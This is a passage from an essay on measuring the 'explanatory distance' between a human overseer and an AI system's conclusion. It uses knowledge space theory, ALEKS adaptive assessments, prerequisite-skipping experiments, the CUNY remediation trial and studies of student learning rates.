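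Very able learners might find it easier to skip levels, so Clements, Sarama and colleagues (2020), in *Efficacy of a Learning Trajectory Approach Compared to a Teach-to-Target Approach*, taught arithmetic to two kindergarten classes in a programme for gifted children. About half of the 13 children who followed the levels moved up at least part of a level. Only one of the 12 children in the class that skipped levels did, and six slipped back slightly. That one child also improved at several higher levels, but a third of his lessons had been only one level above his own. Each method was used with only one class, so other differences between the classes may explain some of the gap.

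In these experiments, the teachers of the groups that went straight to the target could demonstrate solutions and give feedback but were not supposed to go back to an easier level. This makes the experiments a good test of whether children need the levels. It also makes skipping levels look worse than it might with an ordinary tutor, who would notice that a child couldn't count past five and help with that.

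#### Experiments in which skipping did as well

Baroody and colleagues think this sort of help explains some of the results in which skipping did no harm. In the first counting experiment, the activities for the target level also involved the lower level, and trainers helped children in every group with both. In the second, trainers had to keep six kinds of lesson separate, sometimes switching between three or more in a day. In the third, half of the children could already occasionally count out the right number.

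These explanations are plausible, but the researchers thought of them after seeing the results, and they had hoped the levels would help. Some of them had also published teaching materials used in the research, although an independent institution oversaw the design and analysis of the shape and gifted-class experiments. They did report all ten experiments, including the five that didn't favour their method. If their account of the first experiment is right, the children who "skipped" a level still learned it, but in the same lesson as the target.

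In the experiments on repeating patterns, the explanation is probably that the trajectory itself was wrong. It treated using letters to describe patterns, such as ABABAB for a row of alternating squares and circles, as an advanced skill and postponed it. The children found this easy, but they had trouble copying a pattern with different objects, which the trajectory had placed at the same level. Letters may even have helped the children who met them early to see which part of the pattern repeats, so following the trajectory probably delayed a useful tool. An overseer's map could contain the same error if the mapmaker puts a simple notation after the ideas that it makes easier.

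In *Systematic review of learning trajectories in early mathematics*, Clements and Sarama (2024) still described the specific contribution of trajectories to children's learning as unclear. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that skipping a step often slows learning and occasionally stops it, but nobody can tell which will happen just from seeing the step on a map.

### Success on the outer fringe

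ALEKS has records of far more learners. It lets students choose what to learn next from their outer fringe, the items for which they have every prerequisite according to the map. Doignon and Falmagne report that in elementary school mathematics, the median probability of success across these items was 0.93, based on 1,940,473 learning occasions.

This is good evidence that the map doesn't often leave out something important. If an item had a prerequisite that the map failed to list, many students would choose the item before they were ready and fail to learn it. At a success rate of 0.93, someone who could try again with the same chance each time would need an average of

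$$\frac{1}{0.93} \approx 1.08$$

attempts per item, or about 11 attempts for ten items. Failures would therefore add only about 8% to the learning time. The median doesn't describe the hardest items, though, and students may have chosen the ones they expected to find easy.

A high success rate on the outer fringe cannot show that the prerequisites are necessary. If the mapmaker added three unnecessary prerequisites to every item, students would take longer to reach each item but would succeed at least as often once they did, so the rate would stay at 0.93 or rise. The rate can therefore help reveal a prerequisite count that is too low, but not one that is too high.

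Finding unnecessary prerequisites requires knowing how often students learn items outside their fringe. A listed prerequisite can hardly be necessary if students who lack it still learn the item 90% of the time, but it probably is if they succeed only 2% of the time. Ordinary ALEKS records can't provide this comparison because the system offers students only items in their fringe. Its assessments sometimes include items outside a student's state, but the answers show what the student can already solve, not what they could learn from a lesson.

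The company could get the missing data by occasionally offering a randomly chosen student an item when the student lacks one of its prerequisites. Until then, the nearest substitute is the data on children who went straight to the target in the learning-trajectory experiments. The proportion who succeeded ranged from none of seven in counting out objects to 30 of 114 in arithmetic.

### Dropping a required course

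Colleges often make whole courses prerequisites. In the United States, a new student who does badly on a mathematics placement test may have to pass remedial algebra, which earns no credit towards a degree, before taking a college-level course. At the City University of New York (CUNY), only 38% of the students who completed the highest remedial mathematics course passed it, according to Education Next's *Reforming Remediation*.

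*Students Assessed As Needing Remedial Mathematics* (Logue, Watanabe-Rose and Douglas, 2015) reports an experiment in which some students skipped remedial algebra. In autumn 2013, the researchers randomly assigned 907 new students at three CUNY community colleges, all of whom had been told they needed remedial algebra, to one of three courses. One group took the usual algebra course, another took the same course with a two-hour weekly workshop, and the third went straight into college-level statistics, also with a two-hour weekly workshop.

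In the statistics group, 56% passed, a higher rate than in the ordinary algebra course. These students were also more likely to have completed college credits after three semesters. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, gave the trial its highest rating in *WWC review of this study* (2018).

*The Long-Term Impacts of Corequisite Mathematics Remediation with Statistics*, a seven-year follow-up, reports that the advantage lasted. Students in the statistics group were 50% more likely to complete a two-year degree within three years and twice as likely to complete a bachelor's degree within five. These are relative increases from a low base, since only 7% of the CUNY students assigned to remediation in 2011 graduated within three years.

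More than half of the students (56%) passed statistics without first passing the algebra course, so the course as a whole was not a prerequisite in the strict sense. This matters more for the question of necessity than the higher graduation rate, which may have little to do with how much students learned. *Corequisite Mathematics Remediation* points out that most students assigned to remedial courses don't pass them, and so cannot graduate. Removing that barrier would help more of them graduate even if they learned no more mathematics than before.

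The trial also compared passing algebra with passing statistics. Lindsay Daugherty, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told The Hechinger Report that the change from algebra to statistics is a big one for many students (*Inside the perplexing study that's inspired college to drop remedial math*). Daugherty had run a randomised trial in Texas in which students went straight into college English with extra support. She said that none of the other studies of replacing remedial courses in this way had found better graduation rates. Statistics may suit these students better than algebra, and a trial that put them straight into calculus could turn out very differently.

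### Why both results can be true

The CUNY trial removed a course, while the experiments with children removed particular steps. An algebra course contains many items, and introductory statistics uses only some of them. To say how unusual a test score of 75 is when the average is 60 and the standard deviation is 10, a student works out

$$\frac{75 - 60}{10} = 1.5.$$

The student has to read a formula, subtract and divide, but doesn't have to factor a quadratic expression, which elementary algebra courses usually include.

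If an algebra course has 100 items and a statistics course relies on ten of them, a map that links whole courses would add 100 steps before statistics, while a map that links items would add ten. A student who already knows six of the ten would have only four left to learn. At 12 minutes each, those four would take 48 minutes to teach, compared with 20 hours for the whole course. All four could be strictly necessary even though the whole course isn't. The maps that link whole textbooks, or whole files in Mathlib, exaggerate the distance in the same way.

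Some of the CUNY students may also have known more algebra than their records suggested. Education Next describes them as students whom the colleges had "assessed as needing remediation", mostly by placement test. That is weaker evidence of what they knew than Baroody and colleagues had for their preschoolers, whom they tested on the exact skill being studied. If a student has already mastered an item, succeeding without another lesson on it doesn't show that the item is unnecessary.

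Students could learn whatever was still missing in the weekly workshops. If a student got stuck because they couldn't substitute numbers into a formula, the workshop leader could show them how on the spot. The student would still have to learn that item, so the explanatory distance would be the same, but nobody would have to spend time on the rest of the course. The trainers in the first counting experiment seem to have done something similar without meaning to.

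Teaching steps only when a learner needs them works best when each step is short. A pharmacist can more easily stop to explain to a hospital manager that a liver enzyme converts codeine into morphine than stop to teach a concept that takes six weeks of practice. Baroody and colleagues suggest that a learner may be able to skip even a necessary level if the next level is only a small advance, or if the teaching is good enough to cover both together. In either case the learner ends up with both skills, so the map should keep both.

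The CUNY result gives an overseer a reason not to count every item in a required course or qualification when estimating explanatory distance. A board that needs someone to judge an AI system's statistical argument shouldn't assume that the person must first complete a mathematics degree, or even an algebra course. The results with children are a reason not to cut the remaining items just because someone has managed without them, since skipping a helpful item may lose more time than it saves.

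### Choosing which links to test

The claim that $p$ is necessary for learning $q$ is much easier to refute than to confirm. A single person who learns $q$ while demonstrably lacking $p$ shows that $p$ isn't strictly necessary, provided the success wasn't a lucky guess. But if seven people without $p$ all fail to learn $q$, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 35%. To be reasonably confident that it is below 5%, a researcher would need about 59 such people to try and all of them to fail.

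Showing that a step is helpful also takes many people. A new trial would need about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the two groups of beginners in the arithmetic experiment. Testing 20 links separately at that size would take 2,800 people, which is unrealistic for most specialised subjects.

A mapmaker with only a few volunteers should therefore start with doubtful links that add several steps. On the ten-item algebra map, a person who has mastered c, g, h, i and j is three steps from writing the equation of a line, because the map first requires two of the three items on exponents, binomials and graphing lines. The mapmaker could teach a few people in this position to write the equation directly. If some of them learned it without picking up two of those items, the distance for them would be one step instead of three. Data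 from ALEKS students would not show this, because ALEKS wouldn't yet offer the item to students in this position.

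## Finding out what the overseer already knows

Calculating the distance requires the overseer's knowledge state as well as a map. A test with one question per item would reveal that state, but few overseers would sit through several hundred questions. An adaptive assessment, which chooses each question based on earlier answers, takes only about 30. Millions of students have taken one in ALEKS, which provides plenty of evidence about how well it works.

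### How the assessment works

The procedure that Doignon and Falmagne describe starts with a probability for every state on the map. The probabilities can all be equal, or they can reflect how common each state is among similar people. Write $L(K)$ for the probability that the person is in state $K$. The probability that they have mastered item $q$ is the total for all the states that contain it:

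$$P(q) = \sum_{K \ni q} L(K).$$

The program asks about the item whose probability is closest to one half, because a question that the person is almost certain to get right, or wrong, would reveal little. After a correct answer, it multiplies the probability of every state that contains the item by a factor greater than one. After a wrong answer, it does this for every state that lacks the item. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

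$$L_{\text{new}}(K) = \frac{\zeta_K\, L(K)}{\sum_{J} \zeta_J\, L(J)},$$

where $\zeta_K$ is the factor if state $K$ agrees with the answer and 1 if it doesn't.

Suppose people can learn three items only in the order a, b, c. The four possible states each have a starting probability of 0.25. The probability of mastery is 0.75 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.25 for c, so the first question is about b. The person answers correctly, and the factor is 9. The second question is about c, whose probability is now 0.45. The person answers wrongly, and the factor is 5.

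| State | Start | b correct, before rescaling | b correct, after rescaling | then c wrong, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| {a} | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| {a, b} | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| {a, b, c} | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

The probability of mastery is now 92% for a, 84% for b and 14% for c. ALEKS typically counts an item as mastered above 80% and as not mastered below 20%. By that standard, the assessment is finished after two questions, neither of which was about a.

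The factor is how many times more likely the answer is from someone whose state agrees with it than from someone whose state doesn't. If 90% of people who have mastered an item solve it and 10% of the others guess it, the right factor for a correct answer is 9. In ALEKS the factor is about 35 for a correct answer, 5 for a wrong one and 50 when the student presses the "I don't know" button, according to *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory* (2021), by Uzun, Doble and two colleagues at the company that runs ALEKS. Correct answers count for a lot because students usually have to work out and enter an answer, which makes lucky guesses rare. Wrong answers count for less because they may be careless. If we ignore the "I don't know" button, factors of 35 and 5 correspond to lucky guesses about 2% of the time and careless errors about 20% of the time.

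Falmagne, Cosyn and colleagues, in *Assessing Mathematical Knowledge in a Learning Space*, give two conditions for stopping. No useful question should remain, and the entropy of the probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_{K} L(K) \ln L(K),$$

should be low. Entropy measures how uncertain the program still is about the state. In their example, a sixth grader took an assessment on 108 arithmetic problems with 57,147 possible states. After 24 questions the entropy had fallen from 10.2 to about 3, which is the uncertainty of a choice among roughly 20 equally likely states. The program then picked the most likely one. It may not have been exactly right, but the states that are still likely at the end tend to differ in only a few items.

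### Why 30 questions can cover hundreds of items

If every answer were free of error and ruled out half of the states, 16 questions would be enough to identify one of 57,147 states, because $2^{16} = 65{,}536$. The ALEKS test for placing new college students covers 314 items and has about $10^{23}$ states, so it would take 77 questions under the same assumptions. Students found long tests tiring, so ALEKS stops after 30 questions.

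This works partly because past results show which states are common, so the states don't start out equally likely. Each answer also gives evidence about many items. On the ten-item algebra map, only someone who has mastered everything else can solve the advanced word problem, so a correct answer to it raises the probability of mastery for each of the ten items. Uzun and Doble found that the accuracy of the placement test hardly changed after the tenth question. The test also doesn't have to settle every item. ALEKS labels items whose probability of mastery ends up between 20% and 80% "uncertain" and leaves them out of the student's state.

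No computer can update $10^{23}$ probabilities between two questions, so ALEKS divides a large map into parts. Doignon and Falmagne consider up to about 50 items manageable. Each part is a cross-section of the whole subject, and its states are the original states with all items from other parts removed. This is called a projection. A projection of a learning space is also a learning space, so the same procedure works on each part. After an answer about graphing lines, the program updates the part that contains that item. It then temporarily adds the item to each of the other parts and updates them too, so that the answer can affect the estimate for plotting points even if that item is in a different part. At the end, the program combines the parts into a single state.

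An overseer needs to be tested only on the items that lie on some route to the conclusion. The codeine map from the first section has five items and nine states, so four questions would be enough to identify the manager's state if the manager made no careless errors. Even a conclusion that rests on two hundred items would need a smaller test than a college mathematics course does.

### How accurate the result is

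Every ALEKS assessment includes one randomly chosen extra problem that doesn't affect the result. Researchers can check whether students solve it when it is in their assessed state and fail it when it isn't.

Doignon and Falmagne report such a study of 125,786 assessments and 324 problems. With all the problems pooled, the correlation between a problem being in the student's state and the student solving it (the phi coefficient) was 0.58. The tetrachoric coefficient, which assumes that a continuous quantity lies behind each yes or no, was 0.80, but it tends to be too high. For single problems, the medians were 0.43 and 0.68. Pooling raises the figures because hard problems are rarely in a student's state and rarely solved, so the differences between problems add to the correlation. The single-problem figures are a better guide to how well an assessment can predict whether an overseer has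 mastered a particular item.

Careless errors account for part of the shortfall. When Falmagne and colleagues allowed for each problem's rate of careless errors, the pooled correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.67. On California's standard algebra test, the average correlation between a single question and the total score was 0.36. That test was multiple choice, though, and the researchers warned against hastily comparing two such different assessments.

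Newer studies are much larger. Uzun and Doble analysed 2.8 million college placements. *An Evaluation of a Placement Assessment for an Adaptive Learning System*, by Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues, examines a school placement test that uses a neural network to estimate the probabilities.

| | College placement | School placement |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 2,775,432 | 116,276 |
| Items covered | 314 | up to 501 |
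| Most questions asked | 30 | 16 |
| Items judged mastered | 47%, of which students solved 84% | 42%, of which students solved 83% |
| Items judged not mastered | 36%, of which students solved 10% | 34%, of which students solved 8% |
| Uncertain items | 17%, of which students solved 45% | 24%, of which students solved 42% |

The school test asks about half as many questions and is about as accurate on the items it classifies, but it leaves more items undecided. The company has also tried to shorten its other tests. Matayoshi trained a neural network on more than 1.4 million assessments to predict the final result, and found that stopping early could cut the average length by over 26% with little loss of accuracy. McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, now advertises that the college test takes 25 questions or fewer. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who work for the company or helped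 found it, although the method of checking against a random extra problem is sound.

Suppose a conclusion has 100 prerequisite items and an overseer's results match the college column. The assessed state would lack 53 of them, 36 judged not mastered and 17 uncertain, so the estimated distance would be 53 items. If students know about half of the uncertain items, as Uzun and Doble think, this estimate is eight or nine items too high. A few more questions about those 17 items would correct most of the error.

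The opposite error, crediting the overseer with items they haven't mastered, is harder to detect. Students solved only 84% of the items that the test judged them to have mastered. If students carelessly miss 16% of the items they know, they had mastered all of these items. If the careless error rate is 10%, they had mastered about 93%, and the overseer wouldn't know three of the 47 items credited to them. Those three could do more harm than the eight or nine errors of the first kind, because the overseer would start on later items without having mastered them.

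The test makes more mistakes near the edge of a knowledge state than further from it. In the college data, excluding uncertain items, students solved about 27% of the problems just outside their assessed state and about 70% of those just inside it. If an overseer seems to be two or three steps from a conclusion, every missing item is close to the edge, so the count of missing items could easily be wrong by a large fraction.

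Assessment results also go out of date. Some weeks after learning an item in ALEKS, students solved it about 60% of the time if it was still at the edge of their knowledge state, compared with about 80% if they had learned several layers of material that built on it. An overseer who took an assessment in spring may need another before judging a conclusion in autumn.

### Placement at the University of Illinois

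A test can predict answers to its own questions without being much use for decisions. The University of Illinois offers some evidence on this. Until 2006 it placed new students in mathematics courses on the basis of the ACT, a college admission test, and many students withdrew because they weren't prepared. It switched to ALEKS in 2007. Reddy and Harper, in *ALEKS-based Placement at the University of Illinois*, compared the two methods, and Doignon and Falmagne summarise the change in withdrawals:

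| Course | 2007 compared with 2006 | 2008 compared with 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Business calculus | 57% fewer | 19% fewer |
| Calculus | 49% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Calculus for students with experience | 67% fewer | 42% fewer |

All six figures are improvements, but they vary widely. For every 100 withdrawals from business calculus in 2006, there were 43 in 2007 and 81 in 2008. Withdrawals almost doubled from 2007 to 2008 even though the university used the same test, so something else must have a large effect on them. We have figures for only one year before the change, so we can't tell whether 2006 was typical.

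Other things changed in 2007 too. The university introduced a course to prepare students for calculus, which gave the weakest students an alternative. Students with low scores could study with ALEKS and retake the test, so some of the improvement may have come from the lessons. Enrolment also shifted from business calculus to the most advanced of the three courses. That shift alone would reduce the number of withdrawals from business calculus, though it makes the fall in withdrawals from the advanced course more impressive.

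Comparing students just above and just below a cut-off score is more informative than comparing one year with another, because the two groups are nearly alike except for the course they can take. Ryan, Sajadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of a Math Placement Exam on Calculus 1 Enrollment*, studied engineering students near such a cut-off and judged 80% on the ALEKS test to be an appropriate requirement. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign still requires all incoming freshmen to take the test. But a total score does not show which topics a person has yet to learn, so a hospital that accepted any overseer with 80% could accept one who did not know how morphine affects breathing.

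### Assessments taken with help

The Illinois students took the test without supervision, so some may have had help. Falmagne and colleagues considered this possibility for their own data and were not worried. If a student and a helper answer together, the assessment should find the union of their two states. That union is also a possible state, so the answers are still a fair test of the map. But they do not show what the student knows alone, and the pattern of answers would not reveal the helper. If the helper is an AI system that can solve every problem on the map, the result will be the full set of items and a distance of zero.

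ALEKS data suggest that this is already happening. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students must solve by moving points and lines on the screen. In the eleven quarters after the release of ChatGPT, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem on unsupervised tests rose by 85% relative to graph problems. On supervised tests they fell by 25%, though this estimate rests on 6,698 answers and the fall could plausibly be anything from 2% to 44%. Response times fit the same explanation. Students became about 12% faster on word problems when unsupervised, but not when supervised.

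The assessment should allow overseers only the AI tools they could safely use when making the real decision. If they will have AI tools at work, it is reasonable to let them use tools in the test that are independent of the system under review. But if an overseer relies on that system, or a closely related one, to fill gaps in their knowledge, a mistake in its reasoning could pass straight into their judgement.

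### Following the state while the overseer learns

An ALEKS assessment treats the person's state as fixed while they answer. The state changes once lessons begin, and repeating the whole assessment after every item would be wasteful. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994, updates the estimate each time a learner practises. Khajah's *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* describes it as a popular way for tutoring systems to match exercises to the learner.

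The method follows one skill at a time. Let $p$ be the probability that the learner has the skill, $\beta$ the probability of a careless error, $\gamma$ the probability of a lucky guess, and $\lambda$ the probability that a learner who lacks the skill acquires it during one exercise. After a correct answer, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\gamma}, \qquad p_{\text{next}} = p' + (1-p')\lambda.$$

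The first equation updates the probability using the answer as evidence, much as ALEKS does. The second allows for learning from the exercise. With $p = 0.4$, $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, a correct answer raises the probability to 0.75, and allowing for learning raises it to 0.80. After a wrong answer, the two steps give 0.08 and then 0.26.

*Defining the Scope of Learning Analytics* (2025) notes that the method uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. The method's basic form uses the same $\lambda$ for everyone and treats skills as unrelated, so a correct answer about gene copies would not raise the probability that the manager knows about the enzyme. Researchers have built versions that include prerequisites, and neural networks can learn such connections from data, though Khajah points out that the networks' estimates are hard to interpret. An adaptive assessment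 can find an overseer's starting state, and knowledge tracing can then track their knowledge of the items on the chosen route.

### Finding gaps in conversation

Both methods need a set of test questions, which someone would have to write for each new subject. An overseer trying to understand a conclusion will probably ask questions about it anyway, and these may show what the overseer doesn't yet know.

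*Detecting Knowledge Gaps from Conversational AI Interactions Using Curriculum Prerequisite Graphs* tries this with 1,340 questions that 164 students in a graduate AI course asked a chatbot. A program assigned each question to a topic on the course map or marked it as off-topic. A teaching assistant labelled 70 of the questions by hand, and the program's labels matched 80% of the time. Half of its mistakes came from a misleading keyword. The researchers counted the questions on each topic and compared the counts with a separate survey in which 280 students said what they found difficult. Across 28 topics the rank correlation was 0.49, so the class tended to ask more about the topics it found hard.

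Neither test used the map's prerequisite links. The researchers propose to use them later to trace a student's difficulty with one topic back to an earlier topic the student never mastered. An overseer would need this tracing, but there is no evidence yet that it works. The results so far describe a whole class rather than any one student.

The number of questions can also mislead. Some topics in the course drew many questions because they introduced new terms, though students didn't find them especially hard, and some difficult topics near the end drew few. Silence is even harder to interpret, because a manager who asks nothing about liver enzymes may know all about them or may not have realised that they matter. Questions are probably most useful for deciding where to start testing.

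### Asking the overseer directly

The easiest method is to give overseers the list of items and ask which ones they know. The "I don't know" button in ALEKS provides some evidence about how people answer such questions. Students rarely press it for items in their assessed state, so they seldom deny knowledge they have. How often they admit ignorance depends on the stakes. In an ordinary college algebra course, they pressed the button for about 80% of the problems furthest beyond their state. In the placement test, where a higher score could let them skip a course, they pressed it much less often and tried to answer instead. An overseer whose job depends on being qualified has a similar reason not to admit a gap.

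People can also be honestly mistaken about what they know. Li and colleagues measure this by comparing what students say they know with their test results. Sensitivity is the share of correctly answered items that the student claimed to know, and specificity is the share of wrongly answered items that the student admitted not knowing. Suppose an overseer is tested on 20 items and gets ten right, after claiming to know nine of those ten and six of the others. Sensitivity is then 90% and specificity 40%. If no answers were careless errors or lucky guesses, the overseer doesn't know ten of the items but reports not knowing only five.

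Li and colleagues also built a program that reads students' written reflections and infers what the students think they know about concepts they didn't mention. In a test with 684 students, the program ranked a concept that a student claimed to know above one that the student didn't claim to know about 85% of the time. The test measured how well the program predicts students' beliefs about their own knowledge, so correctly predicting the confidence of a student with large gaps would count as a success.

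People may be especially likely to misjudge how well they understand explanations. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out step by step how each one works. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and found much less of it for facts and procedures. An overseer may therefore judge correctly whether they can read a table of risks, but overestimate how well they understand why a drug is dangerous.

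Help from an AI system can also lead people to overestimate what they know. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 students, in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved results during mathematics practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without it, by 17%. Students who judged their knowledge by how well the practice had gone would have badly overestimated it. An overseer who has just followed a fluent explanation, with the system available to answer every question, faces much the same risk.

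A better check is to ask the hospital manager a question that the explanation didn't answer, such as what codeine would do for a child whose liver enzyme doesn't work, and to give no help. A manager who understands that the enzyme converts codeine into morphine can work out that the child would get little pain relief, but one who remembers only that codeine is dangerous for some children will probably get it wrong, however clear the explanation seemed.

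## How fast novices take the steps

The estimate of learning time so far is based on an assumed twelve minutes per item. Tutoring software records every answer a student gives, so researchers can measure how quickly students improve and how long they take. In school and college courses, a typical student needs about seven practice questions to become fairly reliable at a new skill. Twelve minutes is a reasonable guess for mathematics, but the time varies greatly with the item and with how much the learner already knows.

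### A model of improvement with practice

Researchers who study tutoring records use a unit called a knowledge component, which corresponds roughly to an item in knowledge space theory. It is a skill small enough that practising it on one problem helps with other problems that need it. Each time a learner applies a knowledge component and gets feedback counts as one practice opportunity.

Researchers choose the components by seeing which way of splitting up a skill best predicts students' answers. Working out 2 × 8 − 30 takes a multiplication and a subtraction, which could be two components or a single one called arithmetic. A finer split would also separate 2 × 8 − 30 from 30 − 2 × 8, because working from left to right gives the correct answer to the first, but in the second a student has to know to multiply before subtracting.

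The individual additive factors model describes how accuracy on a component rises with practice. It uses log-odds. If a student answers correctly with probability $p$, the log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50%, 0.62 at 65% and 1.39 at 80%. For student $i$ and component $k$, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta + \theta_i + \beta_k) + (\delta + \delta_i + \gamma_k)\,T_{ik}.$$

The first bracket is the starting level. It adds the typical level $\theta$, the amount $\theta_i$ by which this student is above or below it, and the ease $\beta_k$ of the component. The second bracket is the learning rate, which is the gain in log-odds per practice opportunity. It also has a typical value, $\delta$, and adjustments for the student and the component. $T_{ik}$ is the number of practice opportunities the student has had on that component.

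A student who starts at 65% accuracy and gains 0.09 in log-odds per opportunity reaches 78% after seven opportunities and just over 80% after nine. Equal gains in log-odds become smaller gains in percentage points as accuracy rises. For example, 0.09 adds two points at 65% but less than one at 90%.

### What 27 datasets showed

In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) fitted this model to 27 datasets with 1.3 million observations of 6,946 learners. The courses ranged from late elementary school to college and covered mathematics, science and languages. The students used tutoring systems, educational games or online courses, usually after a lecture or an assigned reading. The researchers counted only the students' first try at each step as right or wrong.

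Koedinger and colleagues found that students differed greatly in where they started but only slightly in how much they gained from each opportunity. They had hoped to identify fast learners and find out what made them fast. The table gives the medians across datasets for students at three points in each ranking.

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 55% | 66% | 75% |
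| Opportunities to reach 80%, ranked by starting accuracy | 13.1 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Opportunities to reach 80%, ranked by learning rate | 7.9 | 7.3 | 6.9 |

The typical learning rate was 0.09 log-odds per opportunity. A slower learner needed only one more opportunity than a faster one to reach 80%, while a student with a low starting level needed nine more than a student with a high one. Learning rates varied more in the language courses than in mathematics or science, perhaps because languages require more memorising. The number of opportunities predicted performance much better than elapsed time did. A version of the model that used calendar time instead of opportunities fitted best in only one of the 20 datasets with suitable records.

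Students got about a third of their answers wrong after the lecture or reading. Gagné defines a step as whatever a person can learn from being told, so either many of these components are too large to be single steps or they were explained poorly. An overseer who reads a clear explanation of each item and moves straight on may learn no better than these students did.

Eighty per cent is also a low standard for approving or rejecting a conclusion. If following an argument requires five items, and the overseer has an independent 80% chance of applying each correctly, they will get all five right only about a third of the time. A learner who starts at 65% and gains 0.09 log-odds per opportunity would need about 17 opportunities to reach 90% and about 26 to reach 95%. These figures assume that the learner keeps improving at the same rate, which is doubtful for long practice.

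### How similar learning rates really are

A larger study soon found the same pattern. In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024) first reproduced the original spreads in learning rate for five of the 27 datasets. They then fitted the model to records from MATHia, a mathematics tutor sold by their employer, Carnegie Learning. These records covered six geometry topics in the 2022–23 school year, with 821,890 observations from over 15,000 students.

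Students again differed much more in starting level than in learning rate, but the typical rates were higher than before, between 0.16 and 0.48 log-odds per opportunity. Based on these averages, a typical student would need about eight opportunities to reach 80% on the areas of composite figures but only one or two on the circumference and area of circles. The typical student started above 80% on the properties of parallelograms. These counts are rough because the model estimated the average starting levels poorly. Learning rates varied most for parallelograms, where the 25th and 75th percentiles were 0.118 apart. The typical rate there was 0.45, so a student at the 75th percentile would gain about 30% more from each opportunity than one at the 25th.

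The small spread in learning rates may depend on which answers go into the model. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) closely reproduced the published results using 26 of the original 27 datasets. They then changed only the selection of answers, keeping only each student's first ten attempts at each component in 20 datasets. The estimated spread in starting levels hardly changed, but the standard deviation of learning rates rose by a median of 118%. The median learning rate also rose, from 0.088 to 0.126.

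In nine datasets there were enough data to fit the model separately to short sequences, with ten attempts or fewer, and to longer ones. The spread in learning rates was larger among the short sequences in all nine, usually by a factor of three or more. Four of them show how much the estimates can differ:

| Course | Typical rate, short sequences | Typical rate, long sequences | Spread, short sequences | Spread, long sequences |
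|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school geometry | 0.204 | 0.080 | 0.103 | 0.014 |
| Middle school geometry | 0.284 | 0.127 | 0.095 | 0.013 |
| College language course | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.030 |
| College computer science | 0.157 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.012 |

The shape of learning curves could produce this pattern. People tend to improve quickly at first and then level off, while the model fits a straight line. Suppose one student gains 1 unit of log-odds over the first ten attempts, another gains 2, and neither improves after that. Their average gains per attempt are 0.1 and 0.2 over ten attempts but 0.01 and 0.02 over a hundred, so the gap between them shrinks to a tenth of its size even though each student has learned the same amount as before. Long sequences also strongly influence the fit. In one college course, 16% of the sequences contained 80% of the answers.

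Another possible explanation is that the longest sequences come from students who are stuck, because many tutoring systems move students on once they seem to have mastered a skill. Lee and colleagues did not test these explanations, and they don't treat the estimates from short sequences as the true ones. They conclude that how much learning rates vary is still an open question. The MATHia study used the same model on the same kind of records, so its larger sample doesn't settle the question.

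An overseer learning many items will probably practise each one only a few times, so the estimates from the first ten attempts seem more relevant. As a rough illustration, if the median rate is 0.126 and the typical spread in the full data is increased by 118%, a learner at the 25th percentile of learning rate would need about 8.6 opportunities to go from 65% to 80%, and one at the 75th about 4.7, a gap of about four opportunities instead of one. At the same median rate, a learner who starts at 55% would need about seven more opportunities than one who starts at 75%, so the starting level still matters more than the learning rate.

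### Equal rates can mean unequal time

Even if everyone learned at exactly the same rate, some people would need several times as much practice as others. Justin Skycak, who has taught an accelerated mathematics programme, works through an example in *Critique of Paper*. Student A starts at 75% after the initial instruction and student B at 55%. At 0.09 log-odds per opportunity, the numbers they need to reach 80% are

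$$\frac{1.39-1.10}{0.09} \approx 3.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1.39-0.20}{0.09} \approx 13.2.$$

A teacher watching them would say that A learns faster, although the model gives them the same learning rate.

Koedinger and colleagues attribute differences in starting level mainly to earlier practice. A child who has discussed fractions while making pancakes has already had some practice that the software didn't record. They cite a study of mental rotation in which the learning curves of children and adults matched if one assumed the adults started with about 2,000 more practice opportunities.

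Skycak objects that the starting level also includes whatever a student learned from the lecture or reading just before practice. If two students knew equally little before a lecture but differed greatly after it, the model would count the whole difference as starting knowledge. Skycak recalls students who had mastered the same prerequisites but took very different amounts of time to understand that a derivative is the slope of a tangent line. One boy got the top mark on an advanced calculus exam after practicing about 400 problems, while a class of five averaged 3.6 out of 5 after about 4,000 problems each.

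These are one teacher's recollections, and the boy had also spent three years discussing mathematics with Skycak. But the objection does point to a gap in the evidence. The records that Koedinger and colleagues used begin with practice, so they can't separate what students already knew from what they learned during the lecture. Researchers would have to test students both before and after the lecture to do that.

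Skycak also disputes the word "similar", calculating that students at the 75th percentile learn about twice as fast per opportunity as those at the 25th. This ratio is hard to reconcile with the published counts of 6.9 and 7.9 opportunities, but it is close to the result of the rough calculation from the first ten attempts.

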